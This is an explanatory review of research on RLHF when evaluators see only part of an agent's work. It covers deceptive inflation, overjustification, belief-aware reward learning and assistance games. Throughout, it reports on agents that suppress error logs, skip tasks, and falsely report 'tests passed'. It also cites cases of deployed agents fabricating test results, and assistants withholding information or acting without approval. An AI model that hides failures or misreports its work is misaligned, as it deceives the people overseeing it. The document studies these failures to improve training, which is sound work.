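At a trust of 0.9, training selects the agent that skips NumPy, because it gets almost full credit for an installation it never attempted and avoids the risk of a visible failure. Its overestimation error is 4.5, so this is deceptive inflation. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification. A default installation had an underestimation error of 0.25 because the evaluator slightly underrated its successes. Skipping removes this error because it leaves no successes to underrate.

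At a trust of 0.1, the evaluator gives little credit for a silent log, so training selects verbose logging. Verbose logging lowers the agent's true value by 0.5 but removes an underestimation error of 2.25. This is overjustification in the ordinary sense, because the agent burdens the evaluator with proof of its work.

Skipping has a higher J_obs than verbose logging when 1 + 5t > p(6 − r), which here means a trust above 0.3. Installing quietly is the best policy, but it never has the highest J_obs, because skipping produces the silent log every time and a quiet installation produces it only when it succeeds. Changing the evaluator's trust therefore only moves the agent between two wrong policies. Skipping loses 2 and verbose logging loses 0.5, so in this case the evaluator does better by being distrustful.

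### How closely the simulations matched

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a synthetic evaluator. This program supplied the exact choice probabilities that the theory assigns to a person with a given belief. They fitted a reward model to comparisons between all pairs of trajectories, using 113,400 training updates, and then computed the policy that scored highest under the learned rewards. They repeated this ten times for each case and got the same policy each time. The naive method, which ignores the evaluator's limited view, produced the failures described above in all four tabulated cases, including the double failure at a trust of 0.9.

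They then fixed the success probability at 0.5 and varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief. In Example A, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In Example B, the simulations matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent kept its verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

The paper doesn't explain the four misses, but they probably arise because the reward model has only one reward per state. The model can represent G_obs exactly in Example A, where G_obs is a sum of such rewards, but not in Example B. There the agent can also try to install NumPy without Python, which always fails, and the model has to use the same reward gap between failing and skipping the install whether or not Python is present. The gap should be 1 without Python and 1 + 5t with it. Any compromise between these values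 makes skipping look less attractive than G_obs implies, which would favour verbose logging, and all four misses are in that direction.

These simulations confirm that the algebra describes what the algorithm does with ideal data in worlds of about seven states. They provide no evidence about how people judge logs, because the synthetic evaluator follows the assumed choice rule by construction.

### Hiding bad luck and revealing good luck

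In these examples, the agent conceals or displays its own work, but Lang and colleagues also describe a case where it conceals something that happened before it acted. For example, suppose an agent takes over a software project that is either healthy, worth 2, or already broken, worth −10. Partly repairing a broken project adds 2, but the repair appears in the log and shows that the project was broken. If the agent does nothing, the evaluator can't tell which kind of project it received.

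An evaluator who thinks the two starting points are equally likely expects −4 from a log with no repair, and knows that a log with a repair is worth −8. Training therefore teaches the agent to leave broken projects alone. This hides damage that the agent didn't cause, but each time the agent loses 2 compared with making the repair.

With the signs reversed, the agent has an incentive to show that it was lucky. Suppose a good starting point is worth 10, a bad one is worth −2, and an unnecessary step lowers the value by 2 but proves that the agent had the good one. If the evaluator considers both starting points equally likely, they expect a value of 4 without the step, but know it is 8 with the step. The agent therefore takes the unnecessary step to raise the evaluator's estimate, which is overjustification.

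People do this too. A manager who takes over a failing project may delay an audit that would reveal its condition, even when the audit would help fix it.

### Good policies that look too good

Deceptive inflation is defined by comparing a policy with the optimal one, so overestimation alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF finds the best policy and the evaluator still overrates it. Suppose an agent can aim for one of four outcomes, a, b, c and d, worth 10, 6, 2 and 0. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. Aiming for a ends in d half the time, while aiming for any of the others always succeeds.

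The best choice is to aim for b, which yields 6, because aiming for a yields only 5 on average. The evaluator expects 8 on seeing either a or b, so training selects b, which scores 8 on J_obs, while aiming for a scores 4.5. The evaluator overrates b by 2 because they think it might have been the better outcome a, but no available policy would have served them better.

The opposite also happens. Suppose b is a disaster worth −100, c is worth 6 and d is worth 2, and aiming for d now occasionally ends in b, while the other three actions always work. The best choice is a, but the evaluator can't tell a from b, so expects −45. Training selects c, which looks worth 4 and, unlike aiming for d, never ends in b. This policy is better than it looks, but it is still worth 4 less than the best one. An audit that compared evaluators' ratings with the true values would show that they had underrated this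 agent, and might miss that training had failed.

### Is overjustification a problem?

Filan suggested to Emmons that an agent that makes an effort to show its work sounds like a good thing, especially to a developer looking for faults to correct in the next version. Emmons largely agreed. He saw overjustification as a sign of tension between keeping people informed and getting the task done, not as a new danger. He also described it as a counterweight within RLHF, because the process that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for correcting evaluators who underestimate its successes.

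Filan suggested that overjustification is the downside of worrying about deception. Evaluators who suspect concealment make the agent prove that it hid nothing, which lowers the return. With a success probability of 0.1, the loss was 3.5. But given that training would never select stopping, the alternative was an agent that hid its failures, so suspicion improved the return from −3.4 to −2.5.

Whether behavior counts as overjustification also depends on what the return includes. In these examples, G covers only one task. A visible failure may teach a developer something that improves many later tasks, and if they value that information, it belongs in G. Some behavior that looks like overjustification would then be worthwhile. But a developer who already knew that the installation was hopeless would learn nothing from watching it fail, and the visible failure would still lower G.

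Filan also noticed a resemblance to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to prove a quality that others can't observe. Emmons pointed out that here someone else bears the loss. The agent's training objective is the evaluator's estimate, which goes up, while the evaluator loses true value.

### Whether this counts as deception

An agent trained on J_obs may suppress errors without knowing that a person will read the log. Lang and colleagues still call the result deceptive, following Park and colleagues' definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs represents what is pursued instead of the truth.

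Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of deception in 2023, which also requires intention. Under a definition like that, the theorem proves nothing about deception, because it doesn't cover what the agent wants or knows. Emmons told Filan that he and his coauthors left this out on purpose, because they wanted a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's internal processes. Such a definition is easier to apply, since nobody has to establish what a neural network intends. The result for the user whose CUDA installation failed is the same whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

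Whether a behavior meets the definition can depend heavily on the evaluator. Filan asked about an agent whose evaluator is bad at forming beliefs, and Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes, for no good reason, that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot has raised the overestimation error, but few people would say it deceived anyone. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training produced the policy. If opening the door earned more approval, training would reinforce it, and the robot would keep opening doors because the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion.

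This answer works for the refrigerator but doesn't remove the dependence. When the odds of success are even and the penalty is 1, the agent that suppresses errors shows deceptive inflation relative to honest logging if the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5. If the suspicion is 0.9, the agent's J_obs falls to 3.3, below the 3.5 for honest logging, and the same commands no longer count as deceptive inflation. In ordinary speech we would probably say that the agent in the second case tried and failed to deceive, but the definition doesn't cover failed attempts.

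Comparing the agent with an optimal policy also causes problems. Emmons and his co-authors considered whether an agent that does nothing is deceptive because it could have made the evaluator's beliefs more accurate by reading out the phone book. They avoided this by counting only beliefs about the return, and by comparing the agent with one that gets the task done instead of one that teaches the evaluator as much as possible. But Filan pointed out that the best policy might happen to inform the evaluator about things that are hard to convey. An agent that never learned to explain those things could then count as deceptive for explaining them less well. The definition also doesn't count an agent as deceptive if it misleads the evaluator no more than the optimal policy does, even if the evaluator ends up with very inaccurate beliefs.

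The choice of definition matters little for training, because the false beliefs and the reward for causing them are the same under either one. It matters more when people interpret a finding of deceptive inflation, because the finding alone is not evidence that the agent is pursuing a hidden plan. The robot hand that seemed to grasp the ball had no conception of an evaluator, but it would still qualify if its evaluators overrated it more than they would have overrated a hand that really grasped the ball.

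## What can be inferred when the evaluator's blind spots are known

Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluators' approval of the robot hand as approval of what the hand actually did. Lang and Forré point out that a developer who knew the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could instead treat it as approval of a real grasp, so even mistaken approval would train the hand to grasp.

Lang and colleagues work out the limits of this correction. They assume that the learner, the algorithm that estimates returns from feedback, knows the evaluator's belief B(s | o) for every observation, as well as the sensitivity β. The evaluator still sees just the log and misjudges the agent, because the correction changes only how the learner interprets the feedback.

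### Treating feedback as an average

In the CUDA task, with a suspicion of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the silent log looks worth −2 to the evaluator. Ordinary RLHF concludes that stopping and a hidden failure are each worth −2. A learner that knows the belief concludes only that they average −2:

0.5 × G(stop) + 0.5 × G(hidden failure) = −2

The true returns of 1 and −5 satisfy this equation, but so do −2 and −2, or 4 and −8. Each log gives one such equation, and the learner looks for returns that satisfy them all.

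Accounting for the evaluator's known blind spots requires one change to the usual training loss. The reward model predicts a return for every trajectory that could have produced a log, and the learner averages these predictions, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each trajectory is, before it compares two logs. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the return functions that minimize this loss are exactly those that would have produced the evaluator's choices, which they call feedback-compatible. More feedback of the same kind can't help the learner choose among these functions.

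### Kernel, image and ambiguity

One of the two sets that determine which return functions are feedback-compatible is the kernel of B, written ker B. It contains every change to the returns that averages to zero over the trajectories behind each log. For example, when the suspicion is 0.5, adding 3 to the return for stopping and subtracting 3 from the return for a hidden failure averages to zero for the silent log.

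Γ adds up the rewards for individual states to give a return function. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that can be produced this way. This limits which changes are possible. For example, a visible CUDA failure passes through the same error state with or without the drivers, so it must carry the same penalty in both cases.

The ambiguity is the overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ. By the paper's Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

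G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant.

To see why, suppose G̃ and G lead to the same choices. Because the sigmoid is invertible, they give the same difference in expected return between any two logs, so B·G̃ and B·G differ by a constant c. The average of a constant is that constant, so G̃ − G − c averages to zero for every log and is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃, G and the constant are all sums of state rewards. Conversely, adding an element of the ambiguity to G changes no log's expected return, so it changes no choice.

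If the evaluator sees everything, ker B contains only zero, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for full observation. If observations are deterministic and some trajectories produce the same log, there are fewer logs than trajectories. The equations alone then can't determine every return, so the learner has to rely on the restriction that returns are sums of state rewards. This restriction is enough in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task.

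### What remains unknown in the CUDA task

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both versions are worth 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the learner could add 10 to the value of the suppressed version and subtract 10 from the normal one without changing the log's average value. If the evaluator thought only 20% of successes involved suppression, adding 10 to the suppressed version would require subtracting 2.5 from the normal one.

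Lang and colleagues use this ambiguity to show that a correct model of the evaluator can still lead to an agent that hides errors. Solving the same equations for the silent logs leaves a second ambiguity, between stopping and hiding a failure. For even odds of success and both beliefs at 0.5, the table shows the true returns and three alternatives that produce identical feedback.

| After installing the drivers | True returns | Successes shifted | Silent log averaged | Stopping overvalued |
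|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Fail, error hidden | −5 | −5 | −2 | −8 |
| Fail, error logged | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Succeed, normal logging | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Succeed, errors suppressed | 11 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| Policy the learner selects | Log errors | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Stop |
| True value of that policy | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

(In the last two columns, the returns for doing nothing and for a hidden failure without the drivers shift by the same amounts.)

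Much smaller shifts can also change the policy. If the learner adds just over 0.5 to the suppressed success and subtracts the same amount from the normal one, it prefers suppression.

The "silent log averaged" column is G_obs, the return function that ordinary RLHF learns. It fits the feedback because assigning every trajectory that could have produced a log the average of their returns leaves that average unchanged. So if observations are deterministic and the evaluator considers only trajectories consistent with the log, G_obs is feedback-compatible whenever it can be written as a sum of state rewards. In such a task, a learner that knows B still can't rule out G_obs, which it would have learned without B.

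The result is worse still in the last column, where the learner stops and earns 1, while ordinary RLHF would have suppressed errors and earned 3. Lang and colleagues give a separate example in which some feedback-compatible returns lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs. Modelling the evaluator correctly therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement.

They suggest that future algorithms could act conservatively when several return functions fit. This is difficult because the functions that fit can differ by shifts of any size. A learner that chose the fixed sequence of actions with the best guaranteed return would try to install CUDA without the drivers, because that plan always ends in a visible failure, while every other plan has a possible outcome whose value the learner can't determine. A cautious learner therefore also needs some limit on how large the rewards can be.

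### Why the NumPy task leaves no ambiguity

In the NumPy task, the only two outcomes that look alike are skipping NumPy and installing it quietly. The learner can infer the value of skipping from other logs.

Without Python, doing nothing leaves an empty log, worth 0, and a failed NumPy installation leaves an error, worth −1. Failing is therefore worth 1 less than not trying. With Python installed, a failed NumPy installation has a return of 0, so skipping NumPy must be worth 1. At a trust of 0.9, the silent log looks worth 5.5, which gives

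0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × G(quiet success) = 5.5.

The learner concludes that a quiet success is worth 6, which is correct. Ordinary RLHF would have valued both outcomes at 5.5.

The same method fails in the CUDA task because the empty log there is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent did nothing or that it hid a failure, so the feedback never isolates the value of doing nothing.

The method also assumes that a failure is equally bad with and without Python. If the evaluator considered one worse, the model would need a separate reward for each, and the ambiguity would return. The assumption is harmless in a task with six states, but real reward models share information across thousands of situations, and nobody has checked which of those situations an evaluator would accept as comparable.

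### Blurred views and blocked views

The learner can sometimes separate two outcomes if different logs mix them in different proportions. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the CUDA evaluator is equally suspicious of the empty log and the log that reports only the drivers. If the suspicion were instead 0.2 for the empty log and 0.5 for the driver log, the empty log would look worth −1.2 and the driver log −2. The learner knows from the visible failures that the drivers are worth 1, so with equal suspicion the driver log would look worth 1 more than the empty log. It looks worth 0.8 less, so the extra 0.3 of suspicion must lower its value by 1.8. The learner can divide 1.8 by 0.3 and conclude that hiding a failure is 6 worse than not trying. This removes the ambiguity about the silent logs, but not the ambiguity about successful installations.

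Disagreement between evaluators could help in the same way. If two people have the same values but different, known levels of suspicion, their ratings of the same silent log give two equations instead of one.

Random noise can also be less harmful than a fixed blind spot. Suppose a grasp is worth 3 and a near miss 1, and a blurry video shows the correct outcome 80% of the time. An evaluator who knows this, and considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand, values a video that looks like a grasp at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and one that looks like a near miss at 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The learner can solve these two equations and recover the true difference of 2. If the camera angle makes the two outcomes look identical, the evaluator values both videos at 2 and the learner can't recover the difference. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for evaluators who reason perfectly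 about the noise and don't rule out any trajectory in advance.

### Three correct policies out of four

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations with a learner that knew the synthetic evaluator's beliefs. The table compares this learner's policies with those of ordinary RLHF.

| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
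| CUDA | 0.5 | Suspicion 0.5 | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Suspicion 0.9 | Attempt, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust 0.1 | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The two NumPy results match the theory's predictions, since neither case has any ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the remaining ambiguity. The second row has the same ambiguity, but the learner still found the best policy, which they attribute to luck.

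The luck was at least consistent, since all ten training runs gave the same policy. It is also less surprising once we check how far the learned returns can be from the truth before the policy changes. When success has a probability of 0.1, successes contribute little to any policy's average. If the evaluator considers the two kinds of success equally likely, the learner would have to overvalue the suppressed one by more than 44, and undervalue the other by the same amount, before it preferred suppression to stopping. With even odds of success, errors of 0.5 are enough to make it prefer suppression to visible logging. In the second row, the learner also only had to avoid large errors, because stopping remains the best choice as long as its learned return is above −2.5, and its true return is 1.

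Better interpretation of the feedback doesn't give the evaluator more information. In the second CUDA case, the evaluator underrates the resulting agent by an average of 5.4. Someone who chose between agents by reading their logs would still reject the best one, even though the learner had found it.

### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

A developer is unlikely to know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small mistakes, provided that the ambiguity is zero. If the assumed belief table differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

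‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q.

The vertical bars denote the overall size of a list of returns. Q is a number that depends on the task and the evaluator's belief but not on the mistake. The error in the learned return and the value lost by the policy therefore both shrink to zero as the assumed belief approaches the true one.

Q can be large, however, when very different return functions would produce almost the same feedback. In the NumPy task at a trust of 0.1, the evaluator values a silent log at 1.5 on average, and a quiet success has only a tenth of the weight in that average. If the learner assumes a trust of 0.05, it infers a value of 11 for a quiet success instead of 6. If it assumes 0.2, it infers 3.5. Overestimating the trust by just over 0.025 is enough to bring back overjustification, because any assumed trust above 0.125 puts the value below 5, the return for a verbose success, and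 training then selects verbose logging again.

In the same task with a true trust of 0.9, the learner's assumed trust can be far off without changing its choice. Any assumed trust above zero puts the value of a quiet success above 5, so the learner chooses the quiet installation.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré apply the same correction to their feature-based version of the evaluator. Their human belief model specifies the features a person cares about, how strongly each one is present in each trajectory, how strongly the person believes it is present in each observation, and which feature values are possible. The return is a weighted sum of the features actually present, and the evaluator's rating applies the same weights to the features they believe are present. In the main version of the theory, the evaluator gives this rating as a number instead of making comparisons.

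In one of their examples, an evaluator sees all of an agent's code but misses a security vulnerability. The table lists the features the evaluator believes are present in five pieces of code. The ratings use illustrative values of −10 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 5 for validity.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
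| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Code D contains a vulnerability, so its rating should be −5. If the evaluator rates only A to D, they never notice a vulnerability, and their ratings are compatible with any value for it. The learner might even conclude that vulnerabilities are good. If the evaluator also rates E, where they do notice a vulnerability, the learner can infer from the difference between E and D that a vulnerability is worth −10, and then correct the rating of D.

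Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity in the return. This is the case if the true features of every trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present in various observations. Here, D's true features match E's believed ones. The learner can therefore infer the return even if the evaluator misses a problem in some cases, as long as the evaluator recognises it in others. But the learner needs some way to detect the vulnerability in D that the evaluator missed.

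### Models that cover the true one

The developer may not know which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a different model can replace the true model if it covers the true model, meaning it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, the learner can use it to recover the correct return without knowing the true model.

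A more flexible model covers more possibilities, but it may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator views the grid from below and can't tell some scenes from their mirror images. If every scene has its own reward in the model, the reward for pressing the button could be 1 higher in one of these scenes and 1 lower in its mirror image without changing any rating. Assuming that mirror images and rotations have the same value removes this ambiguity. The shared penalty for failure in the NumPy task removes ambiguity in the same way.

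For realistic tasks, they propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. A foundation model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, and some research suggests that weighted sums of these numbers correspond to concepts people use. The learner would run the foundation model in a way that imitates the evaluator's understanding and find weights that predict the evaluator's ratings. It would then apply these weights to the model's representation of the whole trajectory.

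Imitating the evaluator is the hard part. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, they would show the model just what the evaluator saw. Training would then be almost the same as ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model would receive only the evaluator's observations when learning from feedback, and the full trajectory when scoring the agent.

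Lang and Forré haven't tested any of this and describe the imitation step as the most speculative part. Even in the simplest version, equal information doesn't guarantee equal beliefs. If a model and a person read the same silent log, one might think a hidden failure was 50% likely and the other 5%. Another problem is that comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant. That constant is harmless in Theorem 5.2, but Lang and Forré warn that it could distort the learned return here, because the total strength of a foundation model's features varies from one input to the next.

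### When the learner has the partial view

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a different problem, in which the learner lacks information rather than the evaluator. Its motivating example is a chatbot that can see a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals or beliefs. The goals and beliefs are part of a latent state, which the learner can't observe directly. The learner estimates this state with a statistical model of how it changes and what observations it produces.

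Errors in this model affect the estimated states, and therefore the reward that the learner infers from comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting error in the reward. One part of their bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Another depends on the model's accuracy, and more comparisons don't remove it. A third comes from an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features.

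The model makes a new error at every step, so they need a condition that stops these errors from building up:

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action from different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the one-step error bound.

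This condition requires the effects of past states to fade fairly quickly, which doesn't happen in many agent tasks. If a failed installation stays failed and a working one stays working, they have no possible next states in common. Then κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the errors might still stay small.

Zolnouri and Cayci contrast their work with a 2024 framework by Kausik and colleagues, in which the learner sees the environment but not an internal state, such as mood, that affects the evaluator's feedback. Lang and colleagues study an evaluator who sees only part of what the agent did. A better estimate of the latent state would help Zolnouri and Cayci's learner, but it wouldn't show the evaluator in the CUDA example an error that the agent had suppressed.

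### Can anyone write down the belief?

One objection to belief-aware learning is that nobody can specify B for a real evaluator. If a log hides whether each of 200 commands succeeded or failed, it is consistent with about 10⁶⁰ possible trajectories. Lang and colleagues note that beliefs also differ from person to person. One alternative they suggest is to train a model to predict the evaluator's belief.

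Ordinary feedback is not enough to train such a model because it doesn't separate what people believe from what they value. Suppose one evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure and considers a hidden failure 6 points worse than stopping, while another thinks the chance is 75% but considers a hidden failure only 4 points worse. Both value the silent log at −2, and their other ratings can also be identical. Yet with even odds of success, an agent that logs its errors is best for the first evaluator, while one that suppresses them is best for the second, who values a hidden failure at −3 and a logged one at −4. The developer would need separate evidence about beliefs, for example from asking evaluators how often they think a silent log hides a failure, and would have to ask again as evaluators revised their beliefs.

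The objection is serious, but the examples suggest it isn't always decisive. In the NumPy task at a trust of 0.9, the learner finds the best policy even if its estimate of the evaluator's trust is far off. In the CUDA task with even odds, it fails even when given the evaluator's exact belief. A rough model of the evaluator may therefore be useful when the other logs determine what the hidden outcomes are worth. When they don't, a developer would gain more by showing evaluators which command the agent ran than by measuring their beliefs more precisely.

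## When the agent influences what the evaluator sees

The basic model leaves out agents that tell the evaluator what they did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

### A report of "tests passed"

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and its fixes work 60% of the time. A working fix is worth 10 and a broken one 0. The evaluator reads only the final report, in which the agent writes either "tests passed" or "tests failed". They believe every admission of failure and think a claim of success is true 90% of the time, so they value "tests passed" at 9 and "tests failed" at 0.

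| What the agent does | J | J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the fix, reports truthfully | 6 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Attempts the fix, always reports success | 6 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing, reports success | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first two agents produce the same code. When the fix is broken, the false report raises G_obs from 0 to 9 without changing anything else. The third agent does no work and still scores as well as the second, so training gives the agent no reason to fix bugs. In the CUDA task, only a real success produced a success message, so an agent that suppressed errors still had to attempt the installation. Here the agent can write the success message whether or not it fixed the bug.

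The evaluator's suspicion also deters lying less here. If the evaluator thinks a claim of success is true with probability c, the claim is worth 10c, which beats an admission of failure whenever c is above zero. Suspicion matters only if a false report does harm of its own. If the user releases the broken code because of the report and loses 10, the claim is worth 10c − 10(1 − c), and lying beats admitting failure only when c is above 0.5.

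The earlier results still hold if we count the report as part of the state. Lang and colleagues do something similar in the CUDA task, where they treat a failure with suppressed errors as a separate state from a logged failure. A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can recover the value of a working fix if false reports are not harmful in themselves. If they are harmful, the evaluator's rating of "tests passed" combines the value of a working fix with the harm of a false claim, and the learner can't separate the two.

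Some deployed agents write reports that hide their failures. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a user of the coding platform Replit who said its agent had fabricated data and test results to conceal failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that couldn't open a file, simulated the outcome and answered confidently without mentioning the problem. These cases show that an agent's report can misrepresent its work, but not that training on human feedback caused the behaviour.

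### A person and an assistant with the same goal

An agent that maximises J_obs has a reason to mislead its evaluator. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that even an assistant with exactly the user's goals must sometimes keep information from the user.

In a partially observable assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Each sees only part of the environment, and only the person knows exactly what the reward depends on, so the assistant must learn this from the person's actions. Their policies form an optimal pair if no other pair earns a higher average return. RLHF selects for J_obs, but the assistant in this game maximises J, so anything it hides is for the person's benefit.

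This can reverse the incentive to suppress errors. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. With a log, they run it only after a successful installation and average 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

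Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the environment and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a full error log is more informative than a blank page because anyone could erase the log to get a blank page, but couldn't then recover the log from it.

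They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. That person is less certain than they would be with the full log, but not systematically wrong.

### Hiding versions that won't work

Suppose a person asks an assistant for a list of available CUDA versions. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. Installing a version that is both available and compatible earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but can't tell the person. It can only remove versions from the list.

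The agent's best policy is to remove every incompatible version from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person picking at random succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and always with the filtered one. Each of the 1,023 ways to remove something counts as interference, yet every optimal pair of policies relies on interference. The person can install a version on the list without having to decode anything.

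This is consistent with the classic theorem that more information never hurts a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues show why by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Removing a version from the list, considered alone, hides the fact that it is available. But a person who knows the assistant's policy also learns that every version still on the list is compatible, which the full list wouldn't have told them. The person can't reconstruct either list from the other, so the filtering policy isn't less informative than showing everything.

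At the level of whole policies, there is provably an optimal pair in which the assistant does not interfere with what the person observes. The proof starts with an optimal pair and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one that has the same effects. The person can blur the better observations to match the old ones and then act as before, so the return stays the same.

The assistant also has no need to hide versions if it can tell the person everything it knows, or if it knows nothing the person doesn't. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when the assistant can send messages, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

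An assistant with the right goals may also leave the person out of a decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the assistant can act, shut itself off or wait for the person's approval. In one example, acting means running code that deletes files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. An assistant that always asks for approval gets an average payoff of 1. One that runs code for the old system without asking, but asks about code for the new one, averages 1.75, because the old code does little damage on the new system. More information never lowers the best shared payoff in this game, but giving the person more information can make the optimal assistant ask for approval less often.

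### Learning preferences from a false choice

An assistant may also alter what a person sees in order to learn what they want. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job, and the assistant later picks one for them. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether AMD or Intel made its CPU. The assistant doesn't know which they prefer in either case.

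If both computers are optimised for CPUs, the person's choice reveals only the minor preference, between AMD and Intel. But the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine, so that the choice reveals the major preference, between CPU and GPU. In the paper's version, getting the preferred kind is worth 1 the first time and 10 the second. If every preference is equally likely, an honest display earns 1 the first time and an average of 5 the second, when the assistant has to guess the major preference. The false display earns an average of only 0.5 the first time, because the person can't choose between AMD and Intel, but it earns 10 the second time.

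Unlike the filtered list, the false display is interference even at the level of whole policies. It is necessary only if the person takes the display at face value and picks what they like. They could instead agree on a code with the assistant, in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer GPUs", but few people would do this. If they can exchange messages, the assistant can ask what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking about every decision would be cumbersome, which is a fair point about assistants with many decisions to make. In this example, though, asking one question would yield 11, compared with 10.5 for the false display, so asking is better unless the burden of answering reduces the total by more than 0.5.

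The false display also meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the honest one. The person believes they got the computer they wanted the first time, so they overestimate the return by 0.5 on average, and J_obs rises from 6 to 11. But J also rises, from 6 to 10.5, so the person is better off despite being misled.

### When a shorter explanation leads to better choices

The Boltzmann rule gives an assistant another reason to withhold information, even if it knows nothing the person doesn't. Suppose a person has to choose between two options for a terminal command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the person the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that shows which option is better but not by how much.

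With β at 1, a person who reads the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average return of 3.86. A person who reads the summary expects the better option to be worth 4, so they choose correctly 98% of the time in both cases and average 3.93. Reading the manual lowers the average return slightly because the person learns when a mistake would lose little, and makes more mistakes in those cases.

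The calculation doesn't include page length or reading effort, although Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying, plausibly, that people are more likely to misinterpret a long page. The summary's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that people choose less reliably when less is at stake. It also depends on β. When β is 0.25, the manual yields 3.26 and the summary 2.92, because this person makes many mistakes and the manual helps them avoid the most serious ones. The summary's advantage at high β also requires that the withheld information concern only how much better the best option is. If that information could change which option is best, a sufficiently reliable person would do better with it.

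### How much should an assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues studied the trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses among the rest by applying the Boltzmann rule to the numbers they see. The best products to hide are those with the lowest second numbers, counting any number the assistant can't see as 0.5.

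We can calculate the average return exactly in some extreme cases. A "reliable" person always picks the highest number they see, and a "random" one picks any visible product with equal probability.

| Products hidden | Reliable person, assistant sees all its numbers | Random person, assistant sees all its numbers | Reliable person, assistant sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
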